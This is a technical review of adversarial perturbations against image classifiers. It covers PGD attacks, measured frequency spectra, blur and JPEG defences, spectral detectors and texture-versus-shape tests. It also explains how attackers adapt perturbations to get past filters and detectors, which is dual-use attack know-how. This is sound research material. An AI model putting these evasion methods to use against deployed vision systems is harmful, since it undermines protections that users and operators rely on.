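# The frequency and texture structure of adversarial perturbations, and whether disrupting it weakens attacks

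## Adversarial perturbations, image frequencies and the hypothesis under test

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, found by optimization, that makes the model give a wrong output. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep neural networks and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Because the perturbation is small and often looks like fine-grained interference, an obvious defence is to blur, compress or otherwise clean every image before the model receives it. Whether this works, and why it might, depends on the structure of the perturbations.

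### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

An attacker free to change anything could replace the picture with a different one, so every attack needs a budget, ε, which limits the size of the perturbation as measured by a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) must stay within ε, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few places or spread it across the image.

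Researchers usually quote ℓ∞ budgets as fractions of 255 because images typically store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value in a pixel change by up to eight steps. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74.

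These budgets are used for convenience. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. A budget can also allow visible perturbations. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attack product photos on web pages with perturbations of 64/255, which viewers can see but which leave the products recognizable.

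Within the budget, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most raises the model's loss, the number that training pushes down and that grows as the output gets worse. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves by the step size α. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ then limits each value's total change from the original image to ε. The attacker usually adds random noise within the budget before the first step, as the library *Torchattacks* (2020) does. For an ℓ2 budget,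 the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs.

One reason to trust PGD as a test comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In that paper, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better, though their experiment could not rule out rare, isolated perturbations that do more damage. They also used PGD for defence, through adversarial training. In this method, the developer attacks the training images during training and teaches the model to label the attacked versions correctly. A standard model is trained only on ordinary images.

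### Frequency, texture and shape

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness varies across an image. An image of a grey wall that darkens slowly from left to right contains almost only low frequencies. A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide has the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold, which is one light-dark cycle every two pixels along each row, or 0.5 cycles per pixel. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour turns the checkerboard flat grey but hardly changes the wall. This averaging is a low-pass filter, meaning that it keeps low frequencies and removes high ones, as blurring does.

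The Fourier transform makes the idea exact. It writes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and directions, each with an amplitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests fall). The squared amplitudes form the spectrum, which shows how the energy of the image is spread over frequencies. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) does a similar job with cosines alone. For a row of $N$ pixels $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, write the coefficient of the $k$-th cosine as

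$$g[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}$$

where $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{1/N}$ and $\lambda_k = \sqrt{2/N}$ for every other $k$. Each coefficient measures how much of one cosine the row contains, and the cosines weighted by their coefficients add up to the original row again.

In the discrete cosine transform of a row of eight pixels, the $k = 0$ coefficient represents the average brightness. If brightness rises in equal steps along the row, about 99% of the remaining energy is at $k = 1$, the slowest cosine. If the pixels alternate between light and dark, about 82% is at $k = 7$, the fastest, and most of the rest is at $k = 5$. JPEG compression applies the two-dimensional version of the transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives 64 coefficients per block, and then rounds the coefficients. It generally rounds the high-frequency ones more coarsely because people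 are least likely to notice the change.

Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. As a rule of thumb, which underlies the analysis in *Natural image statistics for mouse vision*, power falls roughly with the square of frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. If a perturbation's energy is concentrated at high frequencies, a filter can remove it while removing little of the photograph's own energy. This is much of the appeal of filtering as a defence. But the filter can still remove useful information, because edges and small print also depend on high frequencies.

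A perturbation is an array of numbers the size of the image, so it has a spectrum like any picture. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* follows a typical procedure, taking the Fourier transform of each PGD perturbation, averaging the magnitudes over images and colour channels, and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling allows the shapes of two models' spectra to be compared, but it hides which perturbations had more energy overall.

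"High frequency" has no agreed boundary, so similar terms can refer to different bands. Maiya and colleagues split the 64 DCT bands near the middle, whereas Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, filter the Fourier spectrum by distance from the centre and speak of "mid-to-high" frequencies. The attack algorithm also affects the perturbation's spectrum. Maiya and colleagues point out that the sign function in PGD converts some low-frequency content into high-frequency content, so an ℓ∞ perturbation can contain fine detail that was absent from the model's gradient.

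Texture is a local surface pattern that repeats, such as a zebra's stripes or the weave of a cloth, while shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Texture corresponds only roughly to high frequencies, and shape to low ones, because broad stripes are a low-frequency texture and a crisp outline needs high frequencies. A spectrum also omits the phases, which carry the information about where things are, so a patch of cloth and a patch of shapeless noise can have identical spectra. Evidence that perturbations occupy certain frequencies is therefore not enough to show that they form textures, or that a model mistakes them for textures.

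### What the attacker knows, and how to score a defence

Blur and JPEG compression are input transformations, which are fixed or random operations that change every input before it reaches the model. How well they appear to work depends heavily on what the attacker knows about them.

An unaware attacker has the model, including its weights, and can run PGD on it, but does not know that inputs are transformed before reaching it. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) calls this the gray-box setting, as do Lin and colleagues. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term more broadly, for instance to include an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

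An adaptive attacker has full access to the model and the transformation, and optimizes the perturbation through both. If the transformation is random, the attacker knows its distribution but not the values drawn at test time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the same assumptions about what the attacker knows.

A transfer attacker has access to neither, and instead computes a perturbation on another model and hopes it will also fool the target. This often works. Szegedy and colleagues found that their examples also fooled networks with different numbers of layers and networks trained on different images.

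A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attacker's access to it. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against PGD with full access to its weights, and 64% against perturbations transferred from another network.

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth testing a defence against attackers who don't know about it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for such tests and call success in them an "absolute bare-minimum". They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that designers should assume the enemy knows how a system works, because a widely used method will not stay secret. Lin and colleagues worry that anyone who supplies content to a web page can download the open model behind an AI agent and use it to craft a perturbation, without knowing what defence the agent's operator has placed in front of the model.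 Such attackers plausibly exist, and a defence that stops them has some value. But stopping them is not evidence that the defence would stop attackers who adapt to it, and publishing a defence encourages attackers to adapt.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a defended model handles correctly under a stated attack. Clean accuracy loss is the accuracy that the defence loses on inputs nobody has attacked. Suppose a model labels 76 of 100 photographs correctly, 70 once a blur is in place, and 40 when an attacker perturbs the photographs before the blur. The clean accuracy loss is 6 percentage points and the robust accuracy is 40%. A defence should be judged on both figures, because a transformation that turned every image grey would remove all perturbations but also everything the model needs to recognise the image. Some papers report the attack success rate instead. Guo and colleagues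 define it as the proportion of predictions that the attack changes, so it also counts changes to predictions that were already wrong.

Measured robust accuracy is also biased upward, because each attack is a search that can miss a perturbation that would have worked. The figure is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, as Lin and colleagues note about their own adaptive results. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry between an attacker, who needs only one working attack to break a defence, and the defence's designer, who has to show that no attack can succeed.

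### The hypothesis

The idea behind transformation defences contains three claims, and each can hold or fail separately:

(a) Adversarial perturbations have a characteristic structure, in their frequencies and in the texture-like patterns they form.

(b) Transformations that disrupt this structure make attacks succeed less often.

(c) The reduction survives when the attacker knows the transformation.

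Guo and colleagues made (a) and (b) an explicit design principle. They wrote that perturbations "have a particular structure", illustrated this with pictures of perturbations, and chose transformations that alter the structure to see whether the attack would fail. They tested these mainly against attackers who did not know the defence, though their goals included effectiveness against attackers who did.

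Success with (b) does not prove (a), though the two claims are easy to confuse. Because blur removes high frequencies, a reader who sees it weaken an attack may conclude that the perturbation was concentrated there. Maiya and colleagues argue that the field made this mistake. They say the early successes of blur and JPEG reinforced an assumption that perturbations are high-frequency noise, based mostly on experiments with CIFAR-10. They add that nobody can run the matching control, removing the low frequencies to see whether attacks survive, because the low frequencies also carry information the model needs to recognize the object. Any success of blur could also have a different explanation. PGD tunes a perturbation to the exact values of an image's pixels, so almost any disturbance might spoil it, whatever the perturbation's spectrum.

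Claim (a) remains in dispute. Nie and colleagues base a defence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, on the finding that its internal representation of an attacked image changes abruptly when a filter removes the middle and high frequencies, while that of a clean image changes gradually. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that on vision-language models, which take in both images and text, PGD works well whether the attacker confines it to low frequencies or to high ones. Both results can be true, because unconstrained attacks may concentrate in one band even though another would also work. In that case, a filter would stop the attacks it was designed for, but an informed attacker could switch to another band. Measuring perturbations can show that they have a structure, and comparing attacks with and without a transformation can show that disrupting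 that structure helps, but testing whether the benefit lasts requires attacks optimized through the transformation.

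## Measurements of the spectra of perturbations

Claim (a), that adversarial perturbations have a characteristic structure, can be checked for frequencies by generating perturbations and measuring their spectra. Several groups did this between 2019 and 2025, and their summaries disagree. Some groups describe perturbations as high-frequency, some place them at low or middle frequencies, and some reject all of these labels. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups attacked different models, used different images, and did not all compare the perturbation with the underlying image.

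### How to measure a spectrum

Most of this work follows a procedure like that of Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*:

1. Run PGD on every image in a test set, and keep the attacked images that the model now gets wrong.
2. Subtract each original image from its attacked version, which leaves only the perturbation.
3. Take the Fourier transform of each perturbation. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, this gives a 32-by-32 grid of complex numbers per colour channel, one for each wave.
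4. Take the magnitude of each number, which is the amplitude of its wave, and average it over all the images.

In symbols, the entry of the spectrum at position $(i,j)$ is

$$S[i,j] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x_{\text{adv}} - x)[i,j]|\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the attacked one, $\mathcal{F}$ the Fourier transform and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over images.

The magnitudes have to be computed before averaging. Averaging the perturbations themselves would mostly cancel them out, because a light stripe in one falls where another has a dark stripe. Magnitudes don't depend on where the stripes fall, so a frequency that many perturbations share still shows up in the average. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, illustrate the difference with 1,000 perturbations. Their average in pixel space shows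 no obvious pattern, but their combined spectrum shows a clear one.

Noise drawn independently for each pixel is a useful reference point because its energy spreads evenly over all frequencies. Plots of spectra usually put the lowest frequencies in the centre. On a 32-by-32 grid, the central square of half the width contains 256 of the 1,024 entries, or 25%. If that square is called "low" and the rest "high", 75% of the noise's energy is high-frequency, even though the noise has no structure. Yin and colleagues use a similarly wide "high" band, covering 27 by 27 entries or 71% of the grid, when they measure how much high-frequency energy blur, fog and other image corruptions contain.

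### Standard and adversarially trained models

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against a standard model were spread almost evenly over all frequencies, while those against an adversarially trained model were mostly at low frequencies, much like the energy of ordinary photographs.

They nevertheless describe the standard model's perturbations as leaning towards high frequencies, by which they mean relative to natural images. If a photograph's power falls as the inverse square of frequency, its amplitude falls as the inverse of frequency. Suppose a photograph has an amplitude of 1 at frequency 1 (one cycle across the image). At frequency 16, the highest that a row of 32 pixels can hold, its amplitude is 1/16. A perturbation with an even amplitude of 0.01 is then 1% as large as the image at frequency 1 and 16% as large at frequency 16. Relative to the image, its amplitude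 is 16 times larger at frequency 16 than at frequency 1, and its power is 256 times larger. A perturbation can therefore be evenly spread across frequencies and still be high-frequency relative to the image.

*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports that clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images differ mainly at low frequencies. This is because the perturbations were computed on an adversarially trained network. The result therefore agrees with what Yin and colleagues found for such models, and is not evidence about standard ones.

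Yin and colleagues also mapped the frequencies at which a model is fragile without running any attack. For each position $(i,j)$ in the spectrum, they took the wave $U_{i,j}$ with that frequency and direction, scaled it to length 1, and added it to test images:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $v$ sets the strength of the wave and $r$ is +1 or −1 at random. The colour of the grid at $(i,j)$ shows the model's error rate on the altered images, and the complete grid is the model's Fourier heat map. For CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 test images and noise with an ℓ2 length of 4, more than twice the 1.74 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The noise has to be larger because it isn't optimized for the image.

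The standard model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies but made the model slightly more fragile at the lowest ones. In a related test, the researchers added random noise with an ℓ2 length of 8, restricted to a 3-by-3 square around the lowest frequency, and the standard model had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. Each model's heat map resembles the spectrum of the perturbations that PGD finds for it, which is broad for the standard model and shifted towards the low frequencies for the adversarially trained one.

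### Differences between datasets

Maiya and colleagues showed that these results do not carry over to other datasets. They ran ℓ∞ PGD on networks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. They applied the DCT to the gradient of the model's highest output score with respect to the perturbation, rather than to the finished perturbation, and averaged the result over the validation set. This shows which frequencies in the perturbation most influence the output.

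For the standard CIFAR-10 model, the gradients skewed towards high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. For the standard ImageNet and TinyImageNet models, the gradients were already at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the frequency content of PGD attacks depends heavily on the dataset. They also reject the common claim that adversarial training generally shifts a model's reliance from high frequencies to low ones. The pattern held when they replaced their ResNet-18 network with VGG-16 and when they used ℓ2 attacks.

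Image size makes such comparisons harder. A row of 32 pixels, the width of a CIFAR-10 image, can hold at most 16 cycles, while a row of 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, can hold 112. A pattern with 16 cycles across the image has the highest possible frequency on CIFAR-10 but is in the lowest seventh of the range on ImageNet. To test whether size caused the difference, Maiya and colleagues trained further models on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet images. They saw similar behaviour, and attribute the difference to the datasets themselves.

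Maiya and colleagues measure gradients and treat their spectra as proportional to those of the perturbations. This is only approximately true for ℓ∞ PGD, because its sign step adds high frequencies. For example, if the gradient along a row of pixels is a single slow cosine wave, its sign is a square wave, with about 81% of its energy at the original frequency and the other 19% at higher odd multiples of that frequency.

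### The model's own frequency sensitivity

The training method and the dataset affect both what the model learns and the spectrum of perturbations. Since PGD follows the model's gradient, the simplest explanation is that perturbations get their spectrum from the frequencies the model responds to.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, tested this idea. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, apply the Fourier transform, and calculate the share of the total power at each distance $k$ from the zero frequency:

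$$P_k = \frac{1}{P_{\text{total}}} \sum_{r(u,v)=k} P(u,v)$$

Here $P(u,v)$ is the squared amplitude at position $(u,v)$ in the grid, and $r(u,v)$ is that position's distance from the centre, rounded to a whole number. The list of all $P_k$, averaged over images, is the model's Fourier sensitivity. They prove that transforming the pixel gradient gives the same result as differentiating the loss with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. $P_k$ therefore measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the waves at frequency $k$.

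Standard models were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to low frequencies on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and to the middle of a broad range of frequencies on ImageNet. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are both 32 by 32 pixels, which is further evidence that image size does not explain the differences. Adversarially trained models were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets. Training on noisy or heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images also shifted sensitivity toward lower frequencies.

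The formula sums all the waves in a ring, and larger rings contain more waves, with 8 at distance 1 and 56 at distance 10. So a gradient with a perfectly even spectrum would give a curve that rises over most of the range. The high-frequency peak that Krishnamachari and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 may therefore be consistent with the almost even grid of Yin and colleagues.

When they plotted the spectra of PGD perturbations next to the sensitivity of the models under attack, the two matched closely. A match is not surprising, because PGD builds the perturbation out of gradients. Their stronger evidence comes from changing the sensitivity on purpose. They added a penalty to the training loss, so that the model minimized

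$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFS}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFS}}$ is the share of gradient power outside a chosen band, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A model trained in this way to respond mainly to middle frequencies attracted PGD perturbations with energy mainly at middle frequencies. The images and the attack method were the same as for other models, so the change in the spectrum must have come from the model.

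In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained networks on low-pass-filtered images, keeping only the central 16-by-16 square of the spectrum for CIFAR-10 and the central 32-by-32 square for TinyImageNet. They then attacked the networks on 2,000 test images, using 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. On both datasets, the spectra of the perturbations had a visible square outline with most of the energy inside it, which means the attack concentrated on the frequencies that the model had learned to use.

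These networks had almost no resistance to attack. Under PGD, the CIFAR-10 network trained on filtered images was 0.05% accurate, compared with 51.69% for an adversarially trained one. Low-frequency perturbations are typical of adversarially trained models, but these results show that they do not indicate that a model is robust.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the lower or higher frequencies in a perturbation are more harmful. They filtered finished perturbations to keep only one of the two ranges, then added the result to clean images. For standard models, the high-frequency part was more harmful on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part was more harmful on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100 contains pictures of the same size and kind as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of ten. The difference between datasets may therefore come partly from the distinctions the model has to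 make, and not only from the frequencies in the images.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato) gives a mathematical reason why a network's architecture can make it fragile to single waves. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so a wave that passes through a filter keeps its frequency but becomes stronger or weaker. If a stack of these layers has no nonlinear steps and the image edges wrap around, the pattern it amplifies most is therefore a single wave. Real networks have nonlinear steps, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

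However, experiments on real networks gave similar results. Tsuzuku and Sato added one wave at a time to images and counted how often the prediction changed. On ImageNet, waves with middle frequencies changed the most predictions. Across various architectures, one fixed pattern changed around 40% of predictions at a size of 10/255 and around 70% at 20/255. Networks without convolutions mostly lacked this sensitivity to particular waves, and the waves changed fewer of their predictions.

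### Damage relative to the image

Several recent studies measure the perturbation relative to the image, and most report that its effect grows with frequency. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked 512 ImageNet images using several architectures, attack methods and budgets, then compared each frequency component of the attacked images with the same component of the originals. The damage to both amplitude and phase rose roughly steadily with frequency, and they used this finding to design a purification defence.

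Pei and colleagues measure changes relative to the image, which may be why this result seems to contradict the low to middle frequencies that Maiya and colleagues found on ImageNet. They express the change in amplitude as a percentage of the image's amplitude, which is small at high frequencies, so a small change there gives a large percentage. Their phase measure is also relative in effect, although they record it as a plain angle, because adding a weak wave of the same frequency can move the crests of another weak wave a long way but hardly moves those of a strong one.

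A perturbation can therefore be strongest at low frequencies and still change the image proportionally more at high ones. Suppose that between frequencies 1 and 16 the perturbation's amplitude falls by a factor of 4, while the image's falls by a factor of 16. Relative to the image, the perturbation is then four times as large at frequency 16 as at frequency 1. Pei and colleagues assume that the amplitude of images falls faster than 1/f, the rate in this example, which would make the effect larger.

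Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, conclude that perturbations mainly occupy the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. They used wavelet packets, which split an image into a low-frequency half (labelled a) and a high-frequency half (d), then split each half again. Three rounds give eight bands with labels such as "daa". In each band, they calculated the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked image, which is 1 if the attack has changed nothing.

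Averaged over three datasets, several models and two attacks, the similarity was 0.9996 in the lowest-frequency band, aaa, and 0.647 in daa. If a perturbation is uncorrelated with the image, these values mean that its size is about 3% of the image's content in aaa and about 118% in daa.

How surprising the result is depends on which frequencies daa contains. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the fast part of a slow band. But under a common convention, the letters follow the order of the splits, so daa comes from the fast half, d, and contains the fastest patterns of all. This happens because each split keeps only every second value. A row of pixels that alternates between light and dark becomes constant when only every second pixel remains, so the next split places it in the slow half.

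Their numbers fit this second reading better. The bands would be, from slowest to fastest, aaa, aad, add, ada, dda, ddd, dad and daa. The average similarities fall at every step in that order, from 0.9996 to 0.971, 0.939, 0.899, 0.851, 0.770, 0.692 and 0.647. The similarity for each larger band also lies between the values for the two bands it splits into, which is not always true under the first reading. In the closing section of their paper, they reverse the wording of the abstract and place most perturbations in the lower-frequency parts of high-frequency bands. If the second reading is right, the wavelet results agree with those of Pei and colleagues, and a roughly even perturbation on top of an ordinary photograph would explain both.

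### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. They applied low-pass filters of increasing width to clean and attacked images and measured the networks' accuracy on each.

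With a narrow filter, standard convolutional networks were about equally accurate on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. As the filter let more frequencies through, accuracy on the attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on clean images kept rising. Transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through the middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers work through the low and middle frequencies.

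The absence of a gap under a narrow filter is weak evidence about convolutional networks, because heavy blur leaves them little accuracy for an attack to remove. Huang and colleagues found that a standard network reached only 18% on clean CIFAR-10 images when the filter kept the central 8-by-8 square of the spectrum, where guessing would give 10%. If transformers cope better with blur, a gap could appear under a narrower filter for them, even with the same perturbation spectrum.

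Chen and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem. They combined the low frequencies of attacked images with the high frequencies of the clean originals, and the reverse, so that every image kept its full range of frequencies. The middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage to a standard ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it to an adversarially trained version. They report this test only for convolutional networks.

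The evidence on transformers is mixed. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer for ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. They measured gradients on large images, whereas Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on datasets of small ones, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But together the results do not support a general rule that transformers are vulnerable at low frequencies.

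Chen and colleagues also plotted, on a logarithmic scale, how the average amplitude of attacked images differs from that of clean ones. Even for an adversarially trained model, the attacked images had more high-frequency content, although Yin and colleagues had found mostly low-frequency perturbations for such models. The logarithm makes this another relative measure. The measure also hides small perturbations, because waves with unrelated phases partly cancel. A perturbation 10% as strong as the image at some frequency typically raises the combined amplitude by only about 0.5%, while one as strong as the image raises it by about 41%.

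### Detectors trained on spectra

If perturbations have a regular spectrum, a program should be able to use it to detect attacked images. Detection is a stricter test than measuring an average spectrum, because the program must classify each image individually, without the clean original to subtract.

In *SpectralDefense* (2021), Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues built such a detector for CIFAR-10. They attacked a VGG-16 network, collected about 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, and trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to distinguish the two groups by their magnitude spectra. Each test set was half clean and half attacked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

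| Attack | How the attack limits the perturbation | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | Fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 | 98.1% |
| PGD | Fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 | 93.6% |
| DeepFool | Seeks the smallest change that works | 59.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | Seeks the smallest change that works | 54.7% |

The detector's success on FGSM and PGD is good evidence that these attacks leave a regular trace. A detector trained on FGSM also recognized PGD images well, so the trace is not unique to one algorithm. When Harder and colleagues trained the detector on the phases of the input images, it did little better than guessing on any attack. This suggests that the regularity their simple classifier could use was in the magnitudes of the frequency components rather than their phases.

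They also conclude that attacks act on the middle frequencies, because detectors that used only the lowest or the highest quarter of the spectrum performed poorly. But their frequency scale runs from 0 to 32, while a row of 32 pixels holds frequencies only up to 16. The scale may count the entries of the Fourier transform, whose second half mirrors the first. In the usual order of entries, the "middle" ones would then be the highest frequencies. This would also explain why the two outer quarters gave similar scores, as did the two inner ones.

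Lorenz and colleagues applied the method to AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. At a budget of 8/255, their detector missed no attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 0.7% on ImageNet. Its F1 score on ImageNet, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 87.1%. Together with the miss rate, this implies that about 22% of the ImageNet images it flagged were clean.

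The detector's performance also dropped quickly for smaller perturbations. At 1/255 on ImageNet, the attack still succeeded on 99.9% of images, while the detector missed 43.7% of them. The detector's failures on DeepFool and on Carlini and Wagner's attack are therefore hard to interpret, because those perturbations may have a different spectrum or may be too small to detect.

Results for the individual attacks in AutoAttack suggest that the method of attack also matters. On CIFAR-10, the F1 score was 94% and 91% for the two variants of PGD. It was only 60% for FAB, which looks for minimal perturbations, and 64% for Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. Square had the same 8/255 budget as the PGD variants, so a smaller budget cannot explain its low score.

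Yin and colleagues had already argued against such detectors in general. In their view, the statistics of perturbations are not a well-defined object of study, because they "ultimately depend on how the adversary constructs the perturbation", and this has led to many false claims of detection. A detector learns the patterns produced by the attacks in its training set. An attacker who knows about the detector can optimize for a perturbation that both fools the classifier and has an ordinary spectrum. Harder and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. They list it as an open question, although they cite work in which Carlini and Wagner defeated neural-network detectors in a similar way.

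### Limits of averages over one attack

An average spectrum can hide differences between images. It would have the same two equal peaks if half of the perturbations had all their energy at one frequency and half at another, or if every perturbation split its energy equally between the two. A fixed filter that removed one of these frequencies would stop half of the attacks in the first case, but might only weaken each attack in the second. The detectors show that PGD leaves some regularity in individual images, but not that every perturbation resembles the average.

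A more serious limit is that attacks may also work at frequencies where PGD puts little energy. Yin and colleagues concluded this from their heat map, in which the standard model made errors at almost every frequency even though the noise was not optimized. They expected that an attacker who searched only the low frequencies would easily find perturbations that work, so they saw no reason to expect JPEG compression to protect against the strongest attacks.

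Zhang and colleagues found support for this with an attack that needs no gradients. It changes a few wavelet coefficients at a time, queries the model, and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence in the correct label. When restricted to the lowest-frequency band, aaa, the attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 95.5% of images, with perturbations of about the same ℓ2 length as a budget of 8/255 allows. When restricted to daa, it succeeded on only 63.7%. Relative to the image, FGSM and PGD perturbations had been weakest in aaa and strongest in daa, so a defender who relied on those measurements would have protected daa, even though this attack was more successful in aaa.

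## Texture: tests of what models rely on and of the patterns perturbations form

Spectra alone cannot show whether perturbations form textures. Papers on the subject often conflate the claim that image classifiers rely on texture more than on shape with the claim that adversarial perturbations look like textures, or fool a model by acting as textures. The first claim could be true without the second, because a model that recognizes zebras by their stripes might still fail on a faint pattern that looks nothing like stripes. The difference matters for defences such as image quilting, which replaces an image's local texture by rebuilding the image from small patches of clean ones.

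### The cue-conflict test

The best-known evidence that models rely on texture is an experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the local patterns of another. They define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere. By this definition, many bottles side by side are a texture, but a single bottle is not.

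The test set had 1,280 images from 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used only objects and textures that all four networks in the test could recognize separately, so a network that chose the texture had not simply failed to recognize the object. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of the 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The score is called shape bias:

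$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the object's shape, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match its texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). ResNet-50's top three answers for the cat with elephant skin were an elephant, a lemur and a swan.

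A network's bias toward texture or shape depends on its training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this "Stylized-ImageNet" had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network.

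### Doubts about the test, and later measurements

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) repeated the test on six networks, and each gave a usable answer on only 669 to 877 of 1,200 images. Its figure for AlexNet was 26.4%, far below the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues found with the same images and much the same procedure. Differences of ten or fifteen points between papers may therefore mean little.

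The images also have problems. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the "texture" contains recognizable outlines, so a model that gives the texture answer may be responding to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the conflicting texture from the background but kept it on the object. This raised the shape bias of standard models about as much as training on stylized images does, even though the models had not changed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion based on experiments that suppress features in a controlled way.

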